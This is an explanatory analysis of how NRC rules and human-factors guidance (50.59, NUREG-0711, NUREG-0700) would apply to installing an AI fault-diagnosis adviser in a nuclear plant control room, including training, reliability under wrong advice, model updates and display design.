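If the licensee requests an amendment, the staff must decide how closely to examine the operators' part in it. NUREG-1764, the NRC's guidance on reviewing changes to human actions, bases that decision on how much the whole change would raise plant risk and how much depends on the operator action itself. The staff then adjust the level of review for factors that the risk estimates may not reflect, such as an unfamiliar task or a heavy workload.

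One common measure of an action's importance is its risk achievement worth:

*risk achievement worth* = *risk if the operators always fail the action* / *current risk*

If the estimated chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000 per year, and would be 4 in 100,000 if the crew never isolated a ruptured steam generator, then isolating the generator has a value of 4. An action whose failure barely changed that chance would have a value close to 1.

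The outcome is one of three levels of review. Level I actions, the most important to risk, receive the fullest human-factors review, which uses much of the twelve-element process in NUREG-0711. Level II actions receive a narrower review. For Level III actions, the staff do little more than confirm that the level is correct.

The same adviser might suggest isolating a ruptured steam generator, which could rank high, and choosing a procedure for a minor pump fault, which probably would not. A licensee could also argue that adding the adviser changed neither action, since the operators would still close the same valves. The NRC staff would have to decide whether a new basis for the decision changes the action. It seems better to treat a diagnostic aid as changing the action, because an operator who has accepted the wrong diagnosis may never start the right action.

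*Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), or DRO-ISG-2023-03, offers a more flexible method that helps NRC staff fit a review to the risks and unusual features of a particular design. The NRC wrote it for applicants under Part 53, a new licensing framework meant to suit many reactor types. Staff can also use it to review small or unconventional reactors under Parts 50 and 52, and to help decide how to respond when an existing licensee proposes an alternative to NUREG-0711. It doesn't let the owner of a conventional reactor bypass 50.59, and the NRC still lists license amendments among the uses of NUREG-0711.

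An amendment can also lead to a hearing if someone contests it. A rule for cases noticed on or after 3 December 2026 generally puts contested license amendments on a track for less complex proceedings, usually with a 12-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### Why an "advisory" label does not settle the matter

A licensee may classify the example adviser as non-safety equipment because no automatic safety function depends on it. This classification affects the quality requirements for the adviser's hardware and software, but it does not exempt the adviser from 50.59, which is based on the effect of a change.

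The effect can also grow after installation. In the first month, operators may diagnose a fault themselves before looking at the adviser. Two years later, they may wait for its answer, and newer operators may never have worked regular shifts without it. The equipment would be the same, but losing the adviser would now slow the crew down. A 50.59 evaluation takes place before installation, and a gradual shift in habits does not automatically trigger another.

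If the licensee rewrote an abnormal procedure to tell operators to consult the adviser, it would also have to check whether that changed a procedure described in the safety analysis report. Retraining the classifier or replacing the language model would be another digital change. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that digital equipment may behave and fail differently from the digital equipment it replaces, so the licensee could not assume that a new version was equivalent to the old one. If the supplier updated its model every few weeks, assessing the changes would take a lot of work.

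The NRC's maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, already covers some non-safety equipment, including equipment that operators rely on to mitigate accidents or that the emergency operating procedures use. The rule could cover an AI adviser if those procedures included it, but might not otherwise, even if crews consulted it at every alarm.

A licensee could test for dependence by switching off the adviser on the simulator and timing the crew. If experienced users took much longer than they had before the installation, the adviser would no longer be only advisory in practice. Neither 50.59 nor Appendix D specifically calls for such a repeat test.

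### Operator training and the simulator

Even a change that needs no amendment can affect training. NRC rules require licensed operators to complete continuing training, in cycles of up to two years, to keep them aware of changes to the plant and its procedures. Operators would need to learn which faults the adviser can recognize, what its confidence figure means, and how to work when it is unavailable.

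Plants also train and test operators on a simulator that reproduces their own control room. The industry standard for these simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5, generally allows up to 24 months to add a relevant plant modification to the simulator, or less if training needs it sooner. There is a strong case for adding an AI adviser to the simulator before crews use it in the plant, because otherwise they could first encounter a wrong diagnosis from it during an actual transient.

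The training simulator would need to reproduce more than the adviser's screen. If the developers had trained the adviser on the plant's own simulator, it might be right almost every time there, because it would be diagnosing the same model it had learned from. Crews would then learn to expect more accuracy than the adviser could achieve in the real plant. Instructors would need to be able to make it display a plausible but wrong fault, a late answer or no answer. They would also need to keep the simulator's version of the adviser matched to the one in the control room.

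### The rule changes of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is revising these requirements. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations and guidance, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The NRC published its proposed change to 50.59 on 16 July and took comments until 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule, about three months after the deadline. Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must use the existing criteria.

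The NRC's proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would add an optional paragraph, 50.59(e). A licensee could use calculated changes in the risk of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material to show that an increase under the first two criteria was minimal. The licensee would also have to preserve safety margins and defense in depth. The other six criteria would still apply, so the licensee could not use a low risk estimate to justify a new type of malfunction or a larger radioactive release in an analyzed accident.

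The NRC would require a risk model that fully covers the proposed change and that it had found acceptable in an earlier approved application. For an AI adviser, the licensee would probably have to estimate how often crews using it would make errors, including when its advice was wrong. The 2016 trial of COSS, which involved two crews, could not provide that estimate. A licensee could enter a guess into the model, but the result would be no more reliable than the guess.

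The proposal would also let licensees change some analysis methods without prior approval if the NRC had approved their program for checking models and simulations. This provision applies to methods used in the safety analysis, and approval of the program would not count as approval of the adviser's classifier.

The training rules may change too. The NRC lists Part 55, which covers operator licensing, among the parts affected by a separate rule on reactor licensing and operational oversight. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. A licensee that screened an adviser in late 2026 and installed it in summer 2027 could therefore face different training rules when its crews first used it.

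## What would the twelve-element review under NUREG-0711 ask?

If the example plant's licensee requested an amendment, NRC staff could examine how it designed the adviser as well as what the screen looks like. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) is their guide for this. It divides the work into twelve elements, from setting up a design team to checking how operators perform years after installation, and gives criteria for each.

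Revision 3 of NUREG-0711, by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012), appears to be the current one. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3*, a conference paper by O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012), mentioned plans for a fourth. But in December 2025 NRC researchers still described Revision 3 as the agency's guidance in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The NRC is rewriting its guidance under Executive Order 14300, so an applicant should check which revision is current before filing.

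The criteria are not legally binding, and the staff adjust them to the case. Reviewers would probably use all twelve elements for a new plant but only some for an interface change at an existing one. The applicant (here, the licensee) states which elements apply and justifies leaving any out. For most elements, it submits either a plan describing its method or a report of the results. The plan must be detailed enough that different engineers following it would get consistent results.

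The criteria refer to software like the adviser in at least three places, under operating experience, task analysis and interface design. All the questions about the example adviser below and the suggestions about evidence are inferences from the criteria.

### Criteria for new designs and for modifications

The general criteria apply to new plants and, where relevant, to changes at existing ones. The NRC adds considerations for modifications, so both columns of this table could apply to a licensee installing an AI adviser at an existing plant.

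| Stage | Element | General criteria | Added for modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Program management | Qualified team, with authority to hold back a faulty product | Plan the changeover, involve plant staff, preserve defense in depth |
| | Operating experience | Lessons from earlier designs and other users of the technology | The plant's own experience with the systems being changed and with similar technology |
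| | Function analysis and allocation | Each function assigned to people, machines or both, with a technical basis | Update if the change is likely to shift functions important to safety |
| | Task analysis | What people do, what information they need, how long it takes | Update if important actions change; keep what helps experienced operators |
| | Staffing and qualifications | Enough qualified people for all plant conditions | Reconsider if important actions or control-room technology change significantly |
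| | Important human actions | Identify them and reduce the chance of error | Check whether the change alters any or creates new ones |
| Design | Interface design | Turn task needs into a tested design, and plan for failures | Match the existing interface and support crew coordination |
| | Procedures | Accurate, usable and validated | Revalidate if safety-significant tasks change substantially |
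| | Training | Based on job analysis, with tests of whether it works | Decide whether periodic retraining must change |
| Verification and validation | Verification and validation | Check the interface against tasks and guidelines, then test crews | Check temporary layouts if the work spans several outages |
| Implementation and operation | Design implementation | Installed design matches the tested one | Train before startup, monitor early use, resolve conflicts between old and new displays |
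| | Human performance monitoring | Test conclusions stay valid over time | Performance matches what the applicant assumed when justifying the change |

### The design team and operating experience

The human-factors team needs enough authority to stop an installation until someone resolves a problem. With an AI adviser, the problem might be in an outside supplier's model. The NRC asks applicants to put human-factors requirements in every relevant subcontract and periodically check that suppliers comply. A suitable contract would require the supplier to notify the licensee of each new model version and provide the test results, and would let the licensee refuse the update. The applicant could submit those clauses with its log of unresolved problems.

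Program management also covers defense in depth. For a modification, the NRC asks applicants to preserve defenses against human error, such as an independent check of a risk-important action. If the supervisor and the shift technical advisor both start from the AI's suggestion, the second check is less independent. The licensee could have the shift technical advisor form a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, and use simulator sessions to show that crews follow that rule. The NRC also warns against relying too heavily on programs such as training to make up for weaknesses in the plant's design. By analogy, a warning in a training course would be a poor remedy for a classifier that often names the wrong fault.

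For the operating experience element, the NRC gives a computer-operated support system as an example of a technology whose human-factors issues the applicant should describe. If earlier plants did not use the technology, the applicant should look at other facilities that do. No US control room has a well-documented AI adviser, so the applicant would have to combine evidence from similar systems. The COSS trials provide operators' comments on a display. Equipment-diagnosis software already at some plants could provide records of right and wrong answers, although it is intended for engineers. Airliner collision warnings provide experience with unnecessary alerts. The applicant would need to explain which findings from each case apply to the AI adviser.

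A useful record would list every fault the software displayed, its confidence figure, the cause staff later confirmed, and whether users noticed any error. A vendor's statement that customers respond faster would not be enough, because the NRC wants to know about human errors and their causes.

The NRC also expects interviews with plant personnel on topics that include alarms, failed instruments and past transients. For the adviser, the interviewers could ask which faults crews find hard to tell apart and which sensors crews have stopped trusting. They might learn of a defect that crews already know about, like the leaking relief valve at Three Mile Island, but that the developers' simulator does not include. The applicant can also search the plant's corrective action program, and it can use what it finds to choose scenarios for later crew tests.

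### Why "the operator decides" is not a technical basis

Function allocation is the documented decision about which functions people perform, which machines perform and which they share. The NRC asks for a level of automation for each function. The levels run from manual control to full automation, with three in between:

- *Shared operation:* the machine handles some aspects of a function and people handle the others.
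- *Operation by consent:* the machine takes control when people direct it to, under their close supervision.
- *Operation by exception:* the machine runs by itself except in defined situations that call for a person.

These levels mostly describe who controls equipment, but the adviser doesn't control any. Shared operation is the closest match, because the software proposes a diagnosis and the crew does the rest.

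A reviewer would have good reason to ask for this element, because the adviser gives software part of the situation assessment that the crew used to do alone. An applicant might still try to leave it out. The NRC accepts that an interface change may not need this analysis if the level of automation stays the same, and the applicant could argue that it does because operators made the decisions before and still do.

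Saying that the operator decides doesn't show that the arrangement will work. Under the NRC's criteria, an applicant could base an allocation of tasks on successful operating experience, or automate a task because people would be too slow or imprecise. The applicant should leave a task to people when the task needs their knowledge and judgment, or when they must stay involved to keep their situation awareness. Applicants must also consider the operators' duty to monitor automation, detect its failures and take over. For the adviser, the applicant would therefore have to show that a crew can recognize a wrong diagnosis with the readings and time available.

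This can undermine the usual argument for an adviser. If crews need one because they miss faint signs under pressure, the applicant has to explain why they would catch its errors under the same pressure. The applicant could reasonably reply that checking an explanation can be easier than thinking of one. A crew that might take ten minutes to suspect a tube leak could perhaps confirm it in one minute from the radiation and water-level readings. That reply fails if a stuck radiation monitor gives both the software and the crew the same wrong reading. The applicant would therefore need to make its case separately for each kind of fault.

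Breaking the diagnosis into parts would make the allocation easier to review:

| Part of the diagnosis | Possible allocation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an early change in readings | Adviser and crew | Missed and false detections, compared with existing alarms |
| Proposing a likely fault | Adviser, with the crew free to propose others | Trials with and without the adviser |
| Recognizing a fault outside the adviser's training | Adviser gives a warning, crew decides | Tests with faults left out of the training data |
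| Checking the suggested procedure's entry conditions | Crew | Timed trials in which the suggestion is wrong |
| Diagnosing when the adviser is unavailable | Crew | Regular tests without it |

The NRC also wants applicants to consider all the operators' duties together. Assessing each allocation separately would not show whether the combined work is too much for the crew. For example, checking one AI suggestion may take little effort on its own but be too much in the first minutes after a reactor trip, when the crew is already answering alarms and working through the emergency procedure.

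### Is the function-allocation guidance out of date?

Dickerson and other NRC researchers point out that the main technical basis for this part of the guide, a literature review called NUREG/CR-2623, dates from 1983 (the reference list in NUREG-0711 gives 1982). They doubt that methods from that period still reflect what machines can do or what operators in a digital control room have to do.

Much of that early work built on a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1951. It assigned pattern perception, inductive reasoning and judgment to people, and repetitive work and deductive reasoning to machines. A fault classifier recognizes patterns, a task the list gives to people. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, notes that technology has changed substantially since Fitts, as have the methods and terminology of function allocation.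 Another common criticism is that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. With the adviser, people could be left checking answers that are nearly always right.

Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the division of tasks between people and machines may need to vary with the situation instead of being fixed. They cite earlier NRC work that used the example of computerized procedures, in which software can gather and evaluate information while a person supervises. The adviser would work in a similar way. They also reviewed the literature since 1983 and found that many of the newer allocation methods were still qualitative and descriptive. They propose future work with large language models and simulators to improve the existing methods.

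The criticism has limits. The paper is mainly about new, highly automated reactors, and it accepts that some of the old approaches may suit any technology. The 2012 revision also updated this element for modern automation, and its bibliography includes a 2010 report on interfaces to automatic systems. The requirement to give a reason for each allocation and account for the operators' monitoring duties still works for an AI adviser. But the guide lacks a method for deciding how much diagnosis to give to software whose accuracy varies from fault to fault.

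New guidance on function allocation may follow. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), a conference paper, addresses the subject, and the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) page lists RIL 2026-05, on the technical basis for function allocation and recommendations for guidance. As of 27 August, the page gave the letter's publication date as "TBD", and no published copy had turned up by early October. Publishing the letter would not by itself change the review criteria. An earlier letter by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes includes the standard disclaimer that these letters are not regulatory guidance, although NRC offices may consider them when deciding whether to act.

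### Task analysis and staffing

In task analysis, the analyst describes the work people do under the allocation, then identifies the information, decisions, communication and time it involves. The NRC includes tasks such as using automated support aids, recognizing when automation has failed and carrying out a backup response.

For the adviser, the most useful description would cover a wrong suggestion. Suppose the screen shows a tube leak when the actual fault is a stuck-open relief valve. An operator reads the suggestion, compares it with the procedure's entry conditions, finds normal radiation on the steam side and tells the supervisor. The crew rejects the diagnosis and looks for another. The analysis should identify the reading that would reveal the mistake, who looks at it and what the crew does next.

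The confidence figure adds another decision. The NRC distinguishes between absolute, relative and probabilistic decisions. Checking whether a pressure is below a limit is an absolute decision, whereas acting on "87%" takes a probabilistic one, and existing procedures would not cover how the supervisor should do that. The applicant should be able to explain what a crew would do differently if the figure were 60%, and if the crew would do nothing differently, the figure probably doesn't belong on the screen.

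For important human actions, the time estimate has to include diagnosis and choosing a response. The analyst can count only the displays that would work in that scenario, and must add and justify a safety margin:

*time required* + *margin* ≤ *time available*

In the invented example from the 50.59 discussion, crews had 30 minutes to isolate a ruptured steam generator and took 26 after wrong advice. Adding a 5-minute margin would bring the total to 31 minutes, which is over the limit. With correct advice they took 17 minutes, or 22 with the margin. A licensee that had used the 26-minute result to argue against an adverse effect at screening could still have trouble in the NUREG-0711 review.

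For a modification, the NRC also wants to know what makes the old interface work for experienced operators. Handwritten notes on a panel suggest that the interface falls short somewhere. If a crew keeps a note about a drifting level meter, the designers should find out whether the adviser's software also corrects for the drift.

The staffing analysis then has to show that the crew can do the added work. The NRC asks applicants to consider whether each person can maintain situation awareness and whether team members can still check one another's work. If the supervisor reads the suggestion aloud as soon as it appears, everyone hears an answer before forming their own view. Using a simulator and the smallest crew the plant allows, an applicant could compare that arrangement with one in which a single operator checks the adviser. The applicant could not use the adviser to justify a smaller crew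 than NRC rules require.

### Important human actions

The NRC wants applicants to identify important human actions from two kinds of analysis. The plant's risk model shows which operator errors would raise risk the most, and its safety analyses show which accidents the plant can handle only if operators act in time. An action can be important in one analysis but not the other. For a modification, the applicant also checks whether the change alters any of these actions or creates a new one.

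Isolating a ruptured steam generator could be an important action both before and after the adviser is installed. The adviser might add another important action, recognizing that its diagnosis is wrong. A search limited to physical actions would miss this one because it involves no switch or valve.

The effect on reliability depends on how well crews perform after both right and wrong advice. If *q* is the chance that the adviser is wrong, then

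*P*(crew fails) = (1 − *q*) × *P*(fails after right advice) + *q* × *P*(fails after wrong advice)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without the adviser, crews fail to isolate the generator in time in 1% of cases. With right advice they fail in only 0.4%, but with wrong advice they fail in 20%. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time:

*P*(crew fails) = 0.95 × 0.004 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0138

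The failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%, even though the adviser is right 95% of the time and helps a great deal when it is right. It would reduce the overall failure rate only if it were wrong in fewer than about 3% of cases. If crews failed after only 10% of wrong suggestions instead of 20%, the same adviser would lower the rate to about 0.9%.

A reviewer could therefore conclude little from the 95% figure alone. The applicant would also need trials in which crews received wrong advice. Because those trials would involve few crews, the applicant should show how the result changes across a plausible range of failure rates. Accuracy for tube ruptures matters more here than average accuracy across all faults, most of which would be minor.

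### Interface, procedures and training

The design stage covers the interface, procedures and training together, because a change to one often affects the others. The detailed interface guidelines are in NUREG-0700. NUREG-0711 concerns how the applicant arrived at the design, including the crew's responsibilities when using a computerized operator support system and what happens when equipment fails. A support system that freezes with its last diagnosis still displayed could be worse than a blank screen. The applicant could submit tests of whether operators notice the freeze, and trials comparing how operators perform when the system suggests one fault or several.

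NRC staff review procedures and training under Chapter 13 of the Standard Review Plan, and NUREG-0711 repeats some of those criteria for information. Procedures should be technically accurate and easy to use, and the applicant should try them on a simulator or in the plant where possible. Emergency procedures should be symptom-based, with clear entry conditions. The main choice is where, if anywhere, procedures should include a step for consulting the adviser. An abnormal procedure could include it after the first manual checks. In an emergency, the crew could keep to the existing sequence and treat the adviser's suggestion as extra information. If no procedure mentioned the adviser, each crew would probably develop its own habits for using it.

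The licensee would also have to keep the adviser's suggestions consistent with later procedure revisions. The NRC asks for a plan to control updates so that a change in one place doesn't create a conflict elsewhere. If engineers lowered the radiation reading at which crews should enter the tube-leak procedure, an adviser trained on the old threshold could make no suggestion when the new procedure calls for action. As evidence, the applicant could submit a table linking every suggestion to an approved procedure, its revision number and its entry conditions, along with tests to repeat after each revision.

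The NRC wants applicants to base training on an analysis of the job, teach basic skills before more complex ones and test whether people have learned them. Operators should learn rules for interpreting information, including the signs of a failing interface, and should be able to switch smoothly to a backup. For the adviser, this would mean that operators first learn to diagnose faults without it, so that they have a skill to fall back on.

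Instructors would also have to decide how often the adviser should be wrong in training. If it is wrong in 5% of scenarios, a crew that runs 20 scenarios a year has about a 36% chance of seeing no wrong advice. To practice responding to errors, crews would need to see them more often in training than they occur in the plant. Instructors should tell crews this, or the crews could learn to distrust an adviser that is usually right. The evidence could include test scores for diagnosis without the adviser and the share of wrong suggestions that crews catch, measured before installation and again each year.

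### Verification, validation and installation

Before crew tests, the applicant checks that the interface provides what the tasks need and follows human-factors guidelines. Crews then handle realistic scenarios on a simulator in integrated system validation. The NRC asks for these scenarios to include failed instruments and tasks that procedures don't fully define. Its example is a tube rupture with failed radiation monitors, where operators must work out the cause from slight changes in pressures and levels. That scenario would be an especially good test of the adviser, which could mislead the crew about the same fault.

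When deciding which human engineering discrepancies to correct, the applicant also has to consider their combined effects. An operator might cope with a slow display or an unclear fault name, but not with both during a tube rupture.

The NRC wants confirmation that the installed equipment matches what the applicant tested. An AI adviser's screen could look the same even if the model version were different or a sensor input were wrongly scaled. The licensee could feed recorded plant data to the tested and installed copies and compare their answers. It should also compare the adviser's readings with the existing meters, since the NRC's criteria for modifications cover cases where old and new displays disagree.

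A licensee might want to run the adviser on live data for several months before crews rely on it. The NRC warns that operators can mistakenly use new equipment that isn't yet in service, so it would be safer to show the trial results only to engineers. The NRC also expects a plan to monitor crews' early use of the adviser for problems, including unexpected effects on teamwork.

### Monitoring a model that changes and a plant that drifts

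The last element, human performance monitoring, lasts for the life of the plant. The NRC wants a program that can reveal trends, find the cause of a decline and correct it before it compromises safety. The program should give the most attention to important actions. The NRC does not expect licensees to repeat the full validation periodically. A licensee can build this monitoring into its existing training and corrective action programs, for example by using simulator sessions to check whether crews still complete important actions in time.

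These criteria are about people and do not mention retraining a model or checking whether its accuracy has declined. Some of the general wording could still cover a retrained model, since licensees should ensure that changes to the interface, procedures and training do not harm human performance. The function-allocation criteria also call for keeping the allocation analysis current until the plant is decommissioned. A reviewer could use both to ask about a new model version, but neither specifies which tests to run or how accurate the model must be.

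Suppose a supplier retrains the classifier to stop it from confusing tube leaks with stuck relief valves. Overall accuracy rises from 94% to 96%, but the new version misses small feedwater leaks that the old one caught. Crews used to getting a warning about those leaks could now wait for one that never comes. To catch this, the licensee could:

1. run both versions on the same test cases and compare the results for each fault, including faults the supplier was not trying to fix;
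2. check the confidence figures again, because retraining can change them even when the leading diagnosis stays the same;
3. repeat crew tests for important actions that the changed answers could affect;
4. update the training and the simulator before installing the new version, and keep the old one available in case of problems.

These steps would be in addition to the 50.59 assessment. The licensee could agree in advance on which kinds of changes need new crew tests, so that correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't require the same work as replacing the classifier.

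Drift is harder to notice because the software stays the same while the plant changes. Pumps wear, technicians replace sensors and engineers change operating conditions. Replacing a sensor creates a work order, so a reviewer could ask whether the plant's process for such work includes checking the adviser. But gradual wear might create no record until something failed. Monitoring the operators could also miss a decline in the adviser's accuracy if experienced crews were correcting its mistakes without reporting them.

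The licensee would need to monitor the adviser directly. It could compare each displayed diagnosis with the cause that staff later confirmed, but one plant might have few cases. With 12 confirmed faults a year, an adviser that is right 95% of the time has about an 88% chance of getting at least 11 right. If its accuracy fell to 80%, it would still have about a 27% chance of doing so. Getting at least 11 right in a year would therefore be weak evidence that accuracy had not fallen. Plants with the same system could combine their records, but only for faults and equipment similar enough to compare.

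Readings from normal operation would provide more data. If the software's prediction of a steady flow drifts from the measured value, either the plant or the sensor has changed, and engineers can investigate before a fault occurs. These readings would not show how well the adviser diagnoses a rare accident. For conditions that a licensee cannot measure or simulate, the NRC accepts the closest available information to actual performance. Here that could mean simulated faults with the plant's current sensor noise and equipment wear added. The licensee should also decide beforehand how large a decline would lead it to switch off the adviser, and keep testing whether crews can manage without it.

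## What do the NRC's interface guidelines require of an advisory display, and what do they leave out?

NUREG-0700, the NRC's guide to interface design, has nine guidelines specifically for software that advises operators. They come from a 1994 report, published when such software usually followed rules that engineers had written. Most of them would still help a crew judge an AI adviser, for example by having the software show how certain a diagnosis is. But some were written for software that can list the rules it used, which a neural network can't do.

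In the preface to Revision 3 of the guidelines, O'Hara and colleagues state that a guideline's criterion "is not a requirement" and that reviewers may accept a design that departs from it. The applicant would normally record the departure as a human engineering discrepancy, then correct or justify it. Reviewers can use the guidelines to check a finished screen or the style guide its designers followed. Each guideline has a short criterion and a code for its source report, and often an explanation or example.

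### What changed in Revision 4

*Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines (NUREG-0700, Revision 4)* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) makes minor updates to the sections on information displays, user interaction, large panels, soft controls and communication. The whole document was also edited for readability and consistent formatting. It lists no updates to Section 8, on computer-based procedures, or Section 9, on automation, and both keep their subsections from Revision 3 (July 2020). The guidelines on advice have therefore probably kept their substance. The account below follows the wording of Revision 3, so an applicant should check each guideline against Revision 4 before relying on it.

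The main addition is Section 15, on how a control room's displays work together to support the crew. It covers situation assessment, response planning and teamwork, and brings together the guidance on displays that the whole crew can see. A reviewer could use it to ask where the adviser's screen should go. Showing a suggestion on a large shared panel would help the crew coordinate but weaken independent checks. If the suggestion appeared only at one operator's desk, the supervisor would depend on that operator to report it accurately.

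### The nine guidelines for operator support systems

Section 9.7 covers computerized operator support systems, the category that includes the example adviser. Several of its guidelines concern how the software reaches its advice. Operators should be able to understand the logic of the analysis (9.7-1), so that they can supervise the software and judge its output. When they ask, the software should show its rules, knowledge base and solutions (9.7-3), in as much detail as they choose (9.7-4). It should also be able to list each rule it used and the resulting conclusion (9.7-7). If it can solve a problem in several ways, the operator should be able to select one (9.7-2).

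These guidelines suit a program that follows written rules. For example, it might use the rule "If radiation in steam line B and the water level in steam generator B are both rising, suspect a tube leak in B." An operator who asks why the program reported a possible leak would see that rule and the two readings. The operator might then notice that the rule is sound but the radiation monitor has been faulty since the morning.

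A neural network's answer comes from thousands of numerical weights, and displaying them would not help an operator. Developers can instead estimate how much each reading contributed, for example by replacing it with its normal value and running the calculation again. Suppose the score for a tube leak falls from 87% to 41% without the high radiation reading, but only to 85% without the low pressurizer level. The display could then give radiation as the main reason. Cho and Lee's colored plant diagram gives operators a similar kind of explanation.

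An estimate like this shows which readings changed the score, but the link between a reading and the fault could still be a coincidence in the training data. The estimate can also mislead when readings are correlated. If two radiation monitors usually rise together, replacing one may hardly change the score because the network still has the other. The display would then rank radiation as unimportant even though the whole diagnosis depended on it.

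Under Guideline 9.7-5, the interface should indicate how certain the analysis is and give the reasons for that estimate. The NRC's example is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (the fact is certainly false) to +1 (it is certainly true). Rule-based programs such as MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system from the 1970s, used this scale. They could rate each conclusion separately, so a tube leak and a stuck relief valve could both have a certainty of 0.8. The example adviser's percentages have to add up to 100, so it could never give both faults 80%. An operator who read its "87%" as a certainty factor could wrongly conclude that a second fault was unlikely.

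The criterion also allows weak designs. An interface can "contain" a confidence figure even if the figure is on a page that nobody opens, so Cho and Lee's screen, which hides its confidence figures, could arguably meet the guideline. Section 9.7 does not require a display to show a second possible diagnosis, nor does it require the confidence figure to match how often the software is right.

Under guideline 9.7-6, the software should alert the operator when a problem is beyond its capabilities and, where possible, identify what further knowledge it needs. A rule-based program can easily give the alert when none of its rules match. A classifier needs a separate test for unfamiliar readings, and that test will make mistakes too. Suppose it flags 70 of 100 unfamiliar faults. The other 30 would appear on the screen under the name of a familiar fault. The developers could make the test stricter,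 but it would also flag more familiar faults, and the crew would lose correct advice. The guideline has no criterion for weighing missed unfamiliar faults against lost correct advice.

The last two guidelines concern records. Operators should be able to retrieve earlier exchanges quickly (9.7-8) and print the screens, data and rules from a session (9.7-9). For an AI adviser, a useful record would also include the model version. For a language model, it would also need to include the documents the software retrieved, since the same question may produce a different answer the next day.

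### Guidelines for all automated systems

The rest of Section 9 applies to automation in general, and most of it comes from later research. It fits an AI adviser better because it mainly describes what operators need to know, whatever kind of software they use.

Under Guideline 9.1-9, if automation is more reliable in some situations than others, the interface should show how reliable it is in the current one. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a color code: green when conditions match those the designers planned for, yellow when they start to differ, and red when operators can no longer rely on the automation. The aim is well-calibrated trust, so that operators know when to rely on the system and when to watch it more closely.

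This differs from the certainty of a single diagnosis. Suppose the developers trained the example adviser only on faults at 50% to 100% power, and the plant is at 30% during a startup. The adviser could still display "tube leak, 87%", because the percentage only compares the faults on its list. A red or yellow code would warn the crew that nobody had tested the adviser under these conditions. The screen therefore needs both the color and the percentage, and designers have to work them out separately.

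The interface should also show which inputs the automation is using and the quality of the data (9.1-6). For example, the crew should be able to see when the adviser has excluded a radiation monitor because the monitor failed a check. When a person and a machine share a task, the display should make clear which of them is responsible for each part (9.1-7). The adviser's display could state that an operator must confirm the procedure's entry conditions.

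Operators should be able to ask for the basis of a recommendation (9.3-6). The explanation should at least cover what the recommendation means, what event led to it and what the consequences are. The NRC's stated reason is that operators will not use automation if they cannot understand its basis. That is plausible, but it leaves out the risk that operators will use advice they don't understand, especially if it has usually been right.

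Other guidelines concern interruptions. The interface should notify operators of important changes in the automation's status (9.2-4) and warn them when plant conditions are outside the range in which the automation works reliably (9.3-8). But it should not disrupt their work unless necessary (9.3-10), and operators should not have to cancel a task to respond (9.3-11). After a reactor trip, an unobtrusive message beside the current display would suit most suggestions better than a window covering it.

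Operators should be able to redirect automation, stop it and take over, except where it is mandatory or does something they cannot (9.3-1). The NRC was thinking mainly of automation that controls equipment. For advisory software, the equivalent would be a way to hide the suggestion or switch off the software without losing any plant readings. Procedures should guide operators in using the automation, including when it fails (9.8-1). Section 14 separately covers degraded displays.

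Shared operation, the level of automation closest to the example adviser, has only one guideline of its own, under which the interface should give operators the information they need to coordinate the work (9.5.1-1). The NRC's examples are about coordinating steps, such as waiting for one partner to finish before the other starts. They do not cover shared judgment, where the software proposes an explanation and a person decides whether to believe it.

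### Guidelines for computer-based procedures

If the adviser checks a procedure's entry conditions or opens the procedure on a screen, reviewers would also have reason to use Section 8. Its guidelines come from *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2000). The NRC's interim guidance DI&C-ISG-05 and the industry guide IEEE 1786 also cover computer-based procedures, so an applicant would need to check them too.

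Section 8 most clearly supports letting operators reject advice. Operators should be able to verify the software's assessment of the plant (8.2.1-4) and override any of its information, calculations or evaluations (8.2.1-5). They should also control the pace (8.2.1-2), because they need to stay aware of the decisions they make with the procedure. If an operator's action conflicts with the software's evaluation, the software should issue an alert (8.2.3-2), but the alert should be advisory. The NRC adds that operators need training so that they are not reluctant to go against the software.

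That alert could cause trouble if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the adviser displays a diagnosis of a tube leak, but the supervisor has correctly identified a stuck relief valve and starts the procedure for it. If the software treated its diagnosis as fact, it would warn the supervisor about a correct action. Designers could avoid this by having the software compare the operators' actions only with the procedure the operators have chosen.

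Under guideline 8.2.1-3, the software should analyze procedure steps in a way consistent with how operators analyze them. This is hard for a classifier that weighs hundreds of readings at once, but much easier for software that compares the plant's state with the procedure's written entry conditions. Guideline 8.2.2-1 calls for an alert when those conditions are met. The example adviser could use both methods, but its designers should display the two results separately, because the crew can repeat the check behind "entry conditions met" line by line but can't do that for an estimate such as "tube leak, 87%".

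Even the simple check can go wrong. The NRC warns about underspecified logic, which leaves out considerations an operator would take into account (8.2.2-5). For example, software might mark "radiation above normal" as true as soon as one monitor passes a limit. An operator who knew that technicians had worked on that monitor an hour earlier might check a second one before deciding.

### Two versions of the example screen

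The two sketches below show how much the guidelines could change the example screen. Both use the same diagnostic software and reach the same diagnosis.

| Feature | Screen A | Screen B | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "Tube leak, steam generator B, 87%" | The same, with the test results behind the figure | 9.7-5 |
| Basis | None | Main readings with live values, and more detail on request | 9.3-6, 9.7-3, 9.7-4 |
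| Inputs | None | Sensors in use, with failed ones marked | 9.1-6 |
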